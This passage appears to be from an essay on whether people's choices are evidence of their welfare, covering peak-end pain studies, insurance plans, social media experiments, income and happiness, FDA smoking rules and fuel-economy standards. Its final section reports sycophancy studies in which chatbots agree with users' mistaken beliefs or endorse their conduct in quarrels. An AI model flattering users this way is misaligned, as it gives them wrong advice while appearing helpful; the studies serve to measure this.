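Redelmeier and Kahneman reported a similar pattern among hospital patients in 1996. They asked 154 people having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) and 133 people having kidney stones broken up to report their pain during the procedure. The patients' judgements of their total pain afterwards closely followed the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. The procedures varied greatly in length, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly unpleasant, as Armitage (2025) notes in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*.

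These patients judged past experiences but made no choices. To see whether such memories affect choices, Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, ran a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out, which was uncomfortable but much less painful than what came before. Patients did not know which version they were getting. Those who had the longer version reported less pain in the final minutes (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and afterwards rated the whole procedure as less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9). When asked to rank it against a list of other unpleasant experiences, including two days in bed with flu, 8% of them ranked it the worst, compared with 14% of the others.

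Over about five years, 53% of the patients who had the longer colonoscopy chose to return for another, compared with 48% of the others, a gap that chance could easily have produced. When Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history, the reason for the examination and the doctor's findings, the odds of returning were 41% higher after the longer version, though the plausible range was 2% to 96%. Armitage cites the higher return rate as significant without mentioning the adjustment.

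The patients who had the longer version did not clearly suffer more, either. Their procedures lasted an average of only about a minute longer, and their average pain was, if anything, slightly lower (3.5 against 3.7). The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory of a procedure, but much weaker evidence that people will choose more pain over less. Patients' memories also correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst (0.44) or final pain (0.33).

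The peak-end pattern is less reliable for mild experiences. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) followed up an earlier finding that people are less pleased with a very good gift followed by a lesser one than with the very good gift alone. Its experiments, with 988 people aged 2 to 97, did not show the effect in any age group.

The evidence from daily life is mixed. For *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (2025), Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues asked 1,889 people in Germany and Poland how they felt several times a day for four weeks, then asked them to recall how they had felt. Peaks and ends influenced these recollections more than they should have, but how much more depended on the wording of the question. Many earlier studies of daily life had fewer than 80 participants, and some did not check whether peaks and ends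 mattered after accounting for the average. Because people with high peaks usually have high averages too, studies that skip this check can mistake the effect of the average for an effect of the peak. Research described in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* found that when people in three national samples rated a whole day, the time-weighted average of their feelings predicted the rating best and the end of the day hardly mattered.

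### Whether the cold-water preference was a mistake

In the cold-water experiment, the condition about motives held because nobody else felt the water. If the participants' preference was poor evidence of their welfare, they must have had mistaken beliefs or judged their welfare badly.

Kahneman attributed the participants' choice to memory. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), he wrote that they would certainly have picked the short trial if the experimenters had asked them to choose between the full 90 seconds and only the first part of it. If he is right, the preference rested on ignorance that one sentence could have corrected, and the usual remedy for a false belief applies, which is to tell people the facts and ask again. In *Objective happiness* (1999), he made the broader point that inferring people's experiences from their preferences is "risky", and that judging by peaks and ends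 can lead to "absurd preferences".

But a participant who knew all the facts might still choose the long trial. The memory will last much longer than the extra half-minute, so he may reasonably accept a slightly longer trial that leaves him with a better memory. He may also care about how an experience develops, just as some people would rather have a holiday start badly than end badly. On either view, total pain is only part of what makes one trial better for him than the other, so choosing the trial with more total pain is not a mistake.

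Philosophers have disagreed about what this means for doctors. John Broome thinks it is wrong to add pain to satisfy someone's preference for a better ending, because pain is bad in itself. Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects that explanation and argues that the data can be interpreted in several ways, each of which brings out a different value. A reply, *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000), uses pain science to support her view that the preference need not be irrational. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, thinks the results pose no serious ethical dilemma for doctors, though they may upset some of our assumptions about pain.

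The colonoscopy trial illustrates how a faulty memory could be good for someone. Of the patients who ranked the procedure as the mildest experience on the list, 64% returned for another colonoscopy, compared with 45% of those who ranked it as the worst. A 50-year-old American at the time had about a 5% chance of getting bowel cancer by age 80, and screening can catch it early. A few extra minutes of discomfort leave the patient worse off if only pain counts, but they may benefit her health if they bring her back.

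Armitage objects to doctors secretly extending procedures, because patients would think they should decide whether to undergo extra pain that has no immediate medical benefit. If doctors told patients, the better memories might disappear, but nobody has tested this. A test would also help settle the argument about the cold water, because if informed patients still asked for the longer ending, it would be hard to claim that they had simply misremembered.

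### Insurance plans that cost more whatever happens

Insurance plans that differ only in cost are easier to compare than experiences of pain, which can be added up in more than one way. In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied the choices of 23,894 employees at a large American firm. The plans gave access to the same doctors and treatments. They differed in the premium, which employees pay whether or not they fall ill, and in the share of medical bills that employees pay themselves. That share includes the deductible, the amount a person pays before the insurer starts to contribute.

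The firm had priced the plans so that nearly every plan with a lower deductible cost the employee more overall than an otherwise identical plan with a higher deductible, no matter how ill the employee became. In the following example, the figures are invented and the insurer pays all bills above the deductible.

| Medical bills in the year | Total cost with a $1,000 premium and a $1,000 deductible | Total cost with a $1,600 premium and a $500 deductible |
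|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,600 |
| $500 | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| $1,000 or more | $2,000 | $2,100 |

The second plan saves at most $500 in bills and costs $600 more in premiums, so no amount of caution about illness can justify choosing it. Yet most of the firm's employees chose plans of this kind, and they overspent by an amount equal to 24% of their premiums. Employees on low incomes were more likely to choose them. Most employees who chose these plans did not switch to a better one the next year.

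The researchers then tested several explanations by giving other people hypothetical choices. They concluded that employees chose as they did mainly because they did not understand how insurance works, rather than because the menu was long or because they had an informed wish to avoid high deductibles. The condition about motives presumably held, since people buy health insurance to protect themselves and their families, but the condition about judgement failed.

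The researchers' standard of welfare assumes only that, if two plans provide the same care, the cheaper one is better for the person who pays. Someone might like a low deductible because she dreads a sudden bill, but with the cheaper plan she could set aside the premium savings, cover the larger bill and have money left over. An economist who took the employees' choices at face value would conclude that they were extremely afraid of risk, and might use that to estimate how much other insurance is worth to them.

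The second year's choices also fit Hersch's point that experience teaches people little about insurance. An employee sees what she paid under her own plan, but not what she would have paid under another.

### Social media

Even people with plenty of practice, such as social media users, can make choices that conflict with how they feel. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues recruited about 2,700 American Facebook users shortly before the 2018 midterm elections. They asked each user for the lowest payment they would accept to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The median answer was $100. Among those willing to do it for $102 or less, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and used the rest as a comparison group.

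People who deactivated Facebook gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with family and friends and some watching television alone. They scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than the comparison group on an index of survey questions about happiness, life satisfaction, depression and similar matters. This is a small difference, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. They also knew less about the news, and their political views were less polarised. Several weeks after the experiment, they were using the Facebook app about 22% less than the comparison group.

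If those survey questions measure welfare, the typical user asked for $100 to give up something that made her slightly worse off. Her preference may have rested on a false belief about how a month without Facebook would feel. But people who had spent a month without it asked for only up to 14% less to stay off for another month, so most of the value they placed on Facebook remained after an experience that should have corrected such a belief. Some of that value may reflect things the index leaves out. An objective-list theorist who counts knowledge as a good would also consider the news that users missed, and a user may think it worth feeling a little worse to keep up with her cousins.

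The participants knew they had deactivated, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. The effect reappeared in a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 users. Allcott and a larger team reported in 2025 that, compared with deactivating for one week, six weeks without Facebook improved an index of emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04.

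#### Limits that people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied habit and self-control among about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid one group to use social media and similar apps less for three weeks. That group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%, and still used the apps 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped. Using the apps therefore seems to increase later use.

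The researchers offered another group a tool for setting daily time limits, without paying them to use it. This group reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Someone with no self-control problem would have no reason to restrict her own future choices, so the researchers took people's use of the limits as a sign that many expect to use their phones more than they want to. Using an economic model, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

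Their standard of welfare is what a person wants for herself when she plans ahead. The model of a platform whose users have an impulsive and a considered self also assumes this standard. In this experiment, though, people gave something up to act on their longer-term preferences, which is better evidence than a researcher's decision to trust one self over the other. The planner may still sometimes be wrong, because a person who sets a limit on Sunday may forget how much she will want to talk to a friend on Wednesday night.

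#### Users who would prefer no platform at all

Even when a person is well informed and in control of herself, her use of a platform can be poor evidence that it is good for her. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) found that American college students wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed. But they were willing to pay an average of $28 for TikTok and $10 for Instagram to have other students at their university leave along with them. By this measure, 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would have been better off if the platform had not existed.

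The researchers judged welfare only by the students' own preferences. Both sets of answers can be good evidence because they concern different options. A student who keeps using TikTok prefers being on it to being the only one of her friends who is not. She cannot choose a campus without TikTok, so her use does not show how she would rank that option. An analyst who added up the $59 payments would report a large benefit from a product that many of its users wished did not exist.

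### What people would choose and what they expect to make them happier

In all these experiments, researchers had to find out how people fared. Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones tried an easier comparison in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012). They described pairs of options to about 2,700 people and asked which they would choose and which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. One pair was a job paying $80,000 a year with time for about seven and a half hours of sleep a night, and a job paying $140,000 with time for only six.

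In 83% of cases, on average, people said they would choose the option they expected to be better for their happiness or satisfaction. The exceptions followed a pattern. When one option paid more, for example, more people said they would choose it than expected it to make them happier. Expected effects on their family's happiness, their social status, their control over their lives and their sense of purpose helped explain the exceptions.

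The 83% measures how often people's choices agree with their own predictions of what will make them happy, so an official can't use it to estimate how often pupils prefer the better school lunch. Someone who chooses the $140,000 job because she wrongly believes it will make her happy still counts as a case of agreement. The other 17% of answers need not be errors. A father who takes the better-paid job for his children's sake does not meet the condition about motives, while a woman who takes it because she values her independence may be choosing what is best for her, according to any theory that counts more than happiness.

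Hypothetical answers have no consequences, so the same economists next studied a choice with high stakes. American medical students rank the hospitals where they would like to train, and a central system matches them with places in a way that gives them little reason to disguise what they want. In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014), the economists surveyed 561 students shortly after they submitted their rankings. The students also ranked the same places by how happy or satisfied they expected to be there, and rated features such as prestige.

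These students had good reason to be careful, and most had visited the hospitals they were ranking. Yet their choices implied substantially different trade-offs between features of a training place than their expected happiness did. Their answers to questions about life as a whole, such as one asking them to place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best, came closer to their choices than their answers about happy feelings did. The students' preferences were therefore a fairly poor guide to the welfare they expected if welfare consists in pleasant feelings, but a better guide if it is closer to what people have in mind when they judge their lives overall. The survey does not settle which standard is right, and it did not follow the students to see how they got on.

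### Income and happiness

Most people prefer a higher income to a lower one, and will move house or work longer hours to get it. In *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974), the economist Richard Easterlin compared incomes with survey answers about happiness. Within a country, richer people reported being happier than poorer people. But in the United States, average reported happiness had not risen steadily since the Second World War, although incomes had grown substantially. Economists call this the Easterlin paradox, and Hersch uses it as an example of two measures of welfare that lead officials toward conflicting policies.

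In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the finding, using surveys from many more countries. They compared happiness with the logarithm of income, so they expected a given percentage rise to have the same effect at any level. A rise from $20,000 to $40,000 should matter as much as one from $100,000 to $200,000. Measured this way, income was related to reported life satisfaction about as strongly between countries as within them. They also found that satisfaction tended to rise as economies grew, though the United States was an exception.

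Easterlin replied that his critics had studied periods that were too short. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, so in a study that covers only a few years, the recovery can look like an effect of long-term growth. In *The Easterlin Paradox* (2020), he and Kelsey O'Connor argued that happiness did not rise faster in countries whose incomes grew faster over the long run. They attributed this mainly to social comparison, in which people judge their incomes against other people's. Economists still disagree about which countries and periods to compare.

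Researchers have come closer to agreement about how income relates to happiness within a country. Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day feelings stopped improving with income at about $75,000 a year, although their overall judgements of their lives kept rising. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth found no such ceiling when he asked about 33,000 employed Americans how they felt at random moments. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and published *Income and emotional well-being* in 2023. They found that happiness kept rising with income well beyond $100,000 for most people, but levelled off at around $100,000 among the unhappiest fifth or so.

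This result suggests that a person's preference for more money is usually evidence that it would make her better off, though people with more money also differ in other ways. It does not settle what happens when everyone's income rises. If Easterlin's explanation is right, a pay rise makes a person happier partly because it moves her ahead of her neighbours, and this part of the gain disappears when they all get one. Her preference would still be good evidence about her own pay rise, but an economist who added up such preferences would overestimate the benefits of growth, much as adding up students' payments overestimates the benefits of TikTok.

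The survey answers could also be misleading. Income can grow without limit, but nobody can score higher than 10 on a ten-point scale. A woman who answered "7" in both 1975 and 2005 may have had a better life the second time but rated it the same because she had come to expect more. If many people adjust their scales this way, flat average scores are weak evidence that welfare did not change.

### Patients and the public

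How people value life with an illness depends on whether they have had it. Health economists often measure these values with the time trade-off, which asks people to imagine living for ten years with a condition and say how many years in full health would be just as good. An answer of six years gives the condition a value of 0.6. In *Whose quality of life?* (2003), Peter Ubel, George Loewenstein and Christopher Jepson cite a well-known example in which members of the public valued life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, while dialysis patients valued it at 0.56. The public would give up about six of the ten years to avoid dialysis, and the patients would give up between four and five.

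The gap between the values that patients and the public give to health conditions varies with the condition and the method, and it may be small on average. A 2006 meta-analysis by Dolders and colleagues found no significant difference. Peeters and Stiggelbout (2010) pooled more studies and found that patients gave values about 0.05 higher than the public did when researchers used the time trade-off, but nearly the same values when researchers asked people to choose between risky treatments.

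A likely reason for the gap is that healthy people do not foresee how well they would adapt. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Jason Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues asked dialysis patients and healthy people to report their moods many times over a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy. But healthy people who were asked to predict the moods of someone on dialysis predicted much worse moods than the patients reported. If we judge welfare by momentary mood, the public's preference rests on a false belief, and the patients' preference is the better evidence.

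Welfare can be judged by standards other than momentary mood. A dialysis patient may be cheerful while spending three days a week attached to a machine, and an objective-list theorist would say that she has lost something even if she no longer minds. Her case then resembles that of people who have learned to want little, except that most dialysis patients remember being healthy and can compare. But people who have experienced both conditions can still disagree. Dylan Smith and colleagues found in *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006) that people who had once lived with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, placed a lower value on life with one than current patients did. Either the former patients had forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients were making the best of their condition.

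Researchers could avoid relying on either group's judgements by recording how patients feel. *Measuring Experienced Utility in the Context of Health Economic Evaluation* describes one proposal, which is to use patients' ratings of the worst or best moment and of the end. This takes less effort but leaves out the rest of the experience. It also suits health economics poorly, because health economists multiply the value of a condition by the number of years a person lives with it, and ratings of the peak and end barely reflect how long the condition lasts.

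### Where preferences did best

Randomised experiments can show what an option does to people. Allcott and colleagues could compare similar people with and without Facebook. A survey of users and non-users could not do this, because people who avoid Facebook differ from users in many other ways. But an experiment usually covers a few weeks and a particular group, and it cannot show what would happen if a whole society changed at once. Surveys can cover decades and entire countries, and researchers can use them to study jobs or illnesses that nobody could assign at random. However, survey answers often depend on the same beliefs as choices do. A healthy person who overestimates the misery of dialysis will make the same mistake whether a researcher asks what she would choose or how she would feel.

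None of these studies shows how often people in general prefer what is better for them. Researchers chose most of the cases because they suspected that something would go wrong, so the failures are not a fair sample of people's choices. For example, firms rarely offer thousands of employees a set of plans that are mostly bad value.

Preferences were the weakest evidence of welfare where people had not experienced the alternative, as with dialysis, or got no useful feedback, as with insurance. They were better evidence when people knew their options and the outcome depended mainly on their own choice. The students' hospital rankings came fairly close to what they expected to be good for their lives overall. After a month off Facebook, users still wanted most of the original payment to stay off for another. The 2023 analysis of income and mood also fits people's preference for more money, at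 least when considering one person at a time.

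## Cost-benefit analyses that had to decide what choices show

When a rule changes what people buy, regulators often have to estimate how much better or worse off the buyers become, though experiments leave the question open. The estimate depends on how far the regulators trust what people chose before the rule as evidence of what is good for them. US agencies have had to make this judgement for cigarettes and fuel-efficient cars.

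### The lost enjoyment of smoking

In June 2011 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule requiring the top half of every cigarette pack to show pictures of the damage smoking does. FDA's *Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2011) compared smoking rates in the United States with those in Canada, which had introduced such pictures in December 2000. It estimated that the rule would reduce the number of US smokers by 213,000 in 2013, though the estimate was not statistically significant. It valued the longer lives, better health and financial savings of everyone the pictures would dissuade from smoking over 20 years at between $9.29 billion and $27.50 billion, depending mainly on the value assigned to a year of life.

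FDA did not credit the rule with all of the health gains, because people who stop smoking also lose something they were willing to pay for. Economists measure this loss in consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what she does pay. FDA deducted half of the health gains for this loss in the proposed rule and between 51% and 54% in the final rule.

Suppose the pictures only just persuade a smoker to stop. A pack costs $5 and does $30 worth of damage to his health, but he counts only $28 of that damage when he decides to smoke. If smoking was barely worthwhile to him, he must have valued the pack at $33. When he stops, he gives up $33 of enjoyment, keeps his $5 and avoids all $30 of damage. He gains $2, the damage he had been ignoring. For such smokers, the analyst should deduct from the health gains the share of the harm that they already count.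 If they count all of it, they gain nothing by stopping. FDA accepted this, and noted that its estimated gains could not be positive if all smokers were fully informed, rational and self-controlled.

The FDA treated a purchase as evidence that the smoker gets something worth having, then asked how far to trust that evidence. People mostly smoke for their own sake, so of Hausman and McPherson's two conditions, the one about judgement is in doubt.

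FDA found widely varying estimates of the ignored share. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi had modelled smokers who give too much weight to the present. They estimated the damage at $30.45 a pack and the tax that would correct for this short-sightedness at about $2. FDA calculated an ignored share of 7% from these figures. Elsewhere Gruber suggested a tax of $5 to $10, which implies a share of about 24%. One scholar who commented on the proposed rule put the share at 90%.

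FDA also looked at what smokers will pay to quit. Research by the economist Kenneth Warner and colleagues suggested that nobody would join a quitting programme that cost $350, and that at most 10% of smokers would join a free one, so those interested would pay $175 on average. About 15% of people who join succeed, so success is worth $175 ÷ 0.15, or $1,167, which is $1,444 after adjusting for inflation. FDA had calculated gains of at least $32,000 for each person dissuaded from smoking. Both figures rest largely on willingness to pay, because the agency valued a year of life by what people give up to avoid a risk of death. An analyst who thinks choices define welfare therefore has no obvious way to say which set of choices is right. FDA treated the lower figure as a floor, because it reflects only the mistakes that smokers recognise and act on.

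For its main estimate, FDA took the midpoint between the highest and lowest figures. When it valued the gains at $9.29 billion, the 90% share gave $8.36 billion and the quitting programmes gave $0.37 billion, so it reported $4.37 billion, in effect deducting 53%. This result depends mostly on the 90% share, because the midpoint would keep at least 45% of the gains however small the lower figure was. FDA noted that none of the commenters who proposed high shares had supplied evidence for them.

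### Critics who wanted a smaller deduction, and a larger one

In 2014 FDA proposed extending its powers to e-cigarettes and other tobacco products, and published its *Preliminary Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014) with the proposal. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, the agency deducted 70% this time and did not explain the increase. FDA based the remaining 30% on the same paper by Gruber and Kőszegi from which it had earlier derived 7%.

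Gruber and Warner were among nine economists who reviewed the 2011 analysis. *An Evaluation of FDA's Analysis of the Costs and Benefits* (Chaloupka, Warner and colleagues, 2014) concluded that FDA had substantially underestimated the net benefits of the warnings. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Top Economists Tell FDA Its…*, the economists wanted FDA to leave out nearly all the "lost pleasure". They argued that many smokers get little pleasure from smoking, regret having started, and smoke mainly to avoid withdrawal.

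Their argument is strongest when it concerns which options a purchase compares. An addicted smoker who buys a pack in the morning prefers smoking to withdrawal. He cannot choose a morning without the craving, so the price he will pay is poor evidence of how he would fare as a non-smoker a year later, and no evidence about a teenager who never starts. Similarly, some students who stay on TikTok because their friends do would most like an option that isn't available to them.

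In 2011 FDA had already answered commenters who wanted no deduction. It held that whatever creates demand for a product creates consumer surplus, measured the same way whether or not anyone calls the result pleasure. This is a good answer for measuring consumer surplus, though a weaker one for measuring welfare, because relief from withdrawal is no benefit to someone who would otherwise have had no withdrawal. But FDA could also quote Warner, who wrote with Mendez that smokers get much more than relief from their cigarettes, including relaxation, better concentration and companionship. A deduction of zero would ignore those benefits.

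The Lincoln Daily News reported in 2014 that two FDA economists and one from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had argued for much larger deductions, of up to 99% of the benefits of rules that reduce the use of junk food and alcohol. The economist Pierre Lemieux also thinks FDA deducted too little, and calls its adjustment tampering with consumer surplus.

FDA made a deduction for smokers' lost enjoyment, but Economics for Health (2012), a set of slides on the agency's methods, pointed out that FDA made none when it analysed calorie labels on menus. A diner who reads the label and skips dessert also loses some enjoyment. Her past orders are probably better evidence of her welfare than a smoker's purchases, since skipping dessert does not usually cause withdrawal. If FDA was right to make a deduction for smokers, it should have made one for diners.

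### One calculation, three ways

An analyst can calculate the deduction in three ways, starting from FDA's lowest valuation of the gains to dissuaded smokers, $9.29 billion. Another $0.84 billion in gains goes mainly to other people, through lower insurance premiums and taxes and fewer fires, and does not depend on how the analyst interprets smokers' choices.

If every smoker's choice shows what is best for him, the people who stop gain nothing, and the analyst should count only the $0.84 billion, but if the choices are no evidence of what is best for smokers, the analyst should count the full $9.29 billion.

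The third way is to set the share using evidence about the smokers. About a third of the people FDA expected to dissuade from smoking were young adults aged 24 or under. Each day, more than 2,500 Americans became daily smokers, nearly 1,000 of them under 18. More than 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit and about 44% tried each year, but Economics for Health put the annual success rate at 2.5%. *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, a 2014 national survey, found high levels of regret.

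These facts sort smokers into groups but do not fix how much each group would lose. Suppose an analyst deducts 10% for the young adults, everything for older smokers who do not want to quit, and a quarter for older smokers who do. If each person's health gain is the same size, she keeps

34% × 0.9 + 66% × 70% × 0.75 = 65%,

or about $6.1 billion. The deductions are invented, and they matter. If older smokers who want to quit would lose half of the gain and not a quarter, she keeps 54%, or $5.0 billion.

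| How the analyst reads smokers' choices | Share of gains kept | Gains to dissuaded smokers | Total benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All show welfare | 0% | $0 | $0.8 billion |
| FDA's midpoint in 2011 | 47% | $4.4 billion | $5.2 billion |
| Share set by evidence (illustration) | 65% | $6.1 billion | $6.9 billion |
| None show welfare | 100% | $9.3 billion | $10.1 billion |

FDA's midpoint estimate of the rule's cost was $0.43 billion, so the benefits exceed the cost in every row of the table. The deduction could still have mattered, because FDA also had to report results with future benefits discounted by 7% a year instead of the table's 3%. At 7%, the benefits in the first row fall to about $0.36 billion, just below the cost of $0.39 billion at that rate.

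Analysts have no measure of how much smokers lose by quitting. Regret is a limited guide, because a smoker can wish she had never started and still lose a good deal by quitting. Researchers could find out more by offering help with quitting to a random half of a group of smokers, then comparing how the two halves feel a month and a year later. FDA cited one study that looked at feelings directly, in which Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that cigarette taxes made people who were likely to smoke happier. This suggests that the net gain is positive but does not show how large it is.

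Nobody could check FDA's prediction of how many people would stop smoking, because courts struck down the 2011 graphic warnings, as *Estimated Prevalence of Smoking and Smoking-Attributable Mortality Associated With Graphic Health Warnings* recounts. The agency finished a new set nearly a decade later.

### Car buyers who pass up savings

Suppose the hybrid version of a car costs $1,500 more than the ordinary version and saves $400 of petrol a year for 15 years. At a 3% discount rate, the savings are worth about $4,800 today, so a buyer who turns the hybrid down seems to forgo about $3,300. If a fuel-economy standard leaves only the hybrid on sale, an analyst who ignores her choice will count that $3,300 as a benefit of the standard. An analyst who treats her choice as evidence of her welfare must conclude that the ordinary version gave her something worth at least as much, such as more boot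 space or cash she urgently needed.

The economists Ted Gayer and Kip Viscusi objected in 2013 to how US agencies treated such buyers. They found that most of the benefits the agencies claimed for vehicle, clothes dryer, room air conditioner and light bulb standards were savings to the buyers themselves, and that the effect on greenhouse gases was negligible. They argued that the agencies had simply presumed consumers were irrational. Engineering estimates of how much petrol a car will save leave out everything else a buyer might care about.

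The usual reply is that buyers neglect fuel costs, and there is some evidence for it. Kenneth Gillingham, Sébastien Houde and Arthur van Benthem studied what happened when overstated fuel-economy ratings were corrected on 1.6 million vehicles, which changed the information buyers had but not the cars themselves. Prices moved as if buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs at less than 40 cents. A buyer who values a dollar of fuel savings at 30 cents values the hybrid's savings at about $1,400, so she will refuse to pay $1,500 for them even if she has no other objection to the car.

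But inattention may not be the reason. Hunt Allcott and Christopher Knittel gave new-car shoppers information about fuel costs in two experiments and found no detectable effect on the fuel economy of the cars they bought. If shoppers had only overlooked the savings, the information should have led some of them to choose more efficient cars. They may have been short-sighted, which information would not change, or they may have known what they wanted. Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky ran similar experiments with light bulbs and concluded that moderate subsidies for efficient bulbs might benefit buyers, but that poor information and inattention did not justify banning incandescent bulbs.

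The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets US fuel-economy standards, has used buyers' choices in one part of its analysis and disregarded them in another. In its 2022 and 2024 rules, it assumed that buyers would pay only for fuel savings that arrive within 30 months, then counted savings over a vehicle's whole life as benefits. For the hybrid, this means the agency predicts that the buyer will value the savings at about $1,000 but counts $4,800 as her benefit. It can defend both figures only if she is mistaken to ignore the other $3,800. Researchers could test this by comparing sales of nearly identical hybrid and non-hybrid versions of the same model, and checking whether buyers still refuse the hybrid when a loan covers its extra cost.

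### Official guidance on biased choices

OMB reviews major federal rules and issues guidance, Circular A-4, on how agencies should assess them. In the September 2003 version, OMB told agencies to measure benefits by willingness to pay. It accepted that people sometimes process information badly, but said that this possibility alone did not justify a rule and that an agency should document the problem carefully.

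OMB (2023) replaced this text in November 2023 with a version that treated behavioural biases as a separate reason for regulation. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to withdraw the new version, and OMB did so in February, so the 2003 version is back in force. The gap between the order and the withdrawal is probably why *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) dates the withdrawal to January and *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) dates it to February.

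Under the 2003 text, an agency can still discount a smoker's or a car buyer's choice, but it has to show that the person is making a mistake. FDA could do this fairly well for smokers, citing research in which smokers aged 50 to 65, unlike non-smokers of the same age, underestimated their own chance of dying within ten years. It had much less evidence for any particular percentage discount.

When FDA issued its warnings rule, Cass Sunstein ran the OMB office that reviews regulations. He has since proposed that regulators work from the presumption that outsiders should treat each person as the best judge of what will promote her own welfare, to the extent that she is adequately informed and sufficiently free of behavioural biases. He does not claim that people *are* the best judges, so on his view choices are evidence of welfare. He would let officials override even informed and unbiased choices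 that lead to a life that is bad on any reasonable account, but only after long hesitation. Like Hausman, he hopes that people who disagree about what welfare is can accept the same working rule.

Bernheim defers to choosers more firmly. He separates a person's judgements about what she ultimately wants, which he thinks analysts should accept, from her judgements about how to get it, which can be mistaken. For example, someone who wants an apple may open the wrong box and find a pear. Sunstein replies that regulators deal almost entirely with the second kind of judgement. Even an apple is a means to a tasty or healthy snack, and a person can be wrong about the taste or the health. If so, Bernheim's distinction gives analysts reason to defer to few of the choices that regulators have to assess.

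Sunstein suggests looking at what people choose when they are informed, when they must choose actively instead of accepting a default, when they are not short-sighted or over-optimistic, and when they attend to every feature of the options. Allcott and Knittel's experiments test the first condition for cars, and they give officials little reason to think that better-informed buyers would choose differently. For some products, though, information may be a poor substitute for experience. Sunstein gives the example of a buyer who declines a $75 safety package that includes a reversing camera. If she has never driven with one, her refusal is weak evidence that she is better off without it. An official could ask drivers who have had a camera for a year how much they would want to give it up, but the coffee mug experiment suggests that they will name a higher price than they would have paid for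 it.

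## Experiments on AI systems trained or judged by human feedback

Researchers can easily assign people at random to different versions of a chatbot, whereas regulators can rarely randomize who smokes or who drives a hybrid. In these experiments, researchers ask people what they think of the assistant and separately measure how well it served them. Comparing the two can show how closely ratings match benefit, which ratings alone can't show. Researchers still have to choose a standard of welfare, and they have used several, including correct work, willingness to make up after a quarrel, and mood some weeks later.

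Many of the experiments concern sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### Help with a task that has a right answer

Correctness is the easiest of these standards to apply. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two programs, one meant to predict whether people have high incomes and the other to predict wine quality. Each program had four planted errors. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and could ask a chatbot for help. On one program the chatbot agreed with whatever the student believed the errors were, and on the other it corrected mistaken ideas.

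When students used the chatbot that corrected them, they closed on average 49% of the gap between the faulty program's performance and a fully repaired program's. With the agreeable chatbot they closed 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The sample is small and results varied widely between students, but a difference this large would rarely occur by chance. Yet the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they noticed no difference between them.

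The defeater here is a false belief. Suppose a student thinks a model is too simple when it is really too complex. Her mistake leads the agreeable chatbot to give her bad advice and also makes that advice look right to her. More ratings from students who share her mistake would not expose the problem, but an expert's rating might.

Theories of welfare largely agree about this case. The students wanted to repair the programs, so an informed-preference theorist can say that the students would have preferred the chatbot that corrected them if they had known the difference. A hedonist might not mind much which chatbot the students used, since they enjoyed the exercise equally either way, but would care if the misconceptions later made them lose marks or jobs.

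The researchers showed the solutions to another model, which worked out what each student had misunderstood and passed this on to both chatbots, including the one that corrected students. Assistants don't usually get this help, so although the experiment shows that novices can miss a large difference in quality, it doesn't show how often ordinary assistants would correct them.

### Advice about quarrels

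People also ask chatbots about their relationships, where there are no planted errors to check the answers against. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead used votes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and other users judge whether they were in the wrong. The researchers gave 11 widely used AI models 2,000 posts in which the vote had gone against the writer. On average, the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

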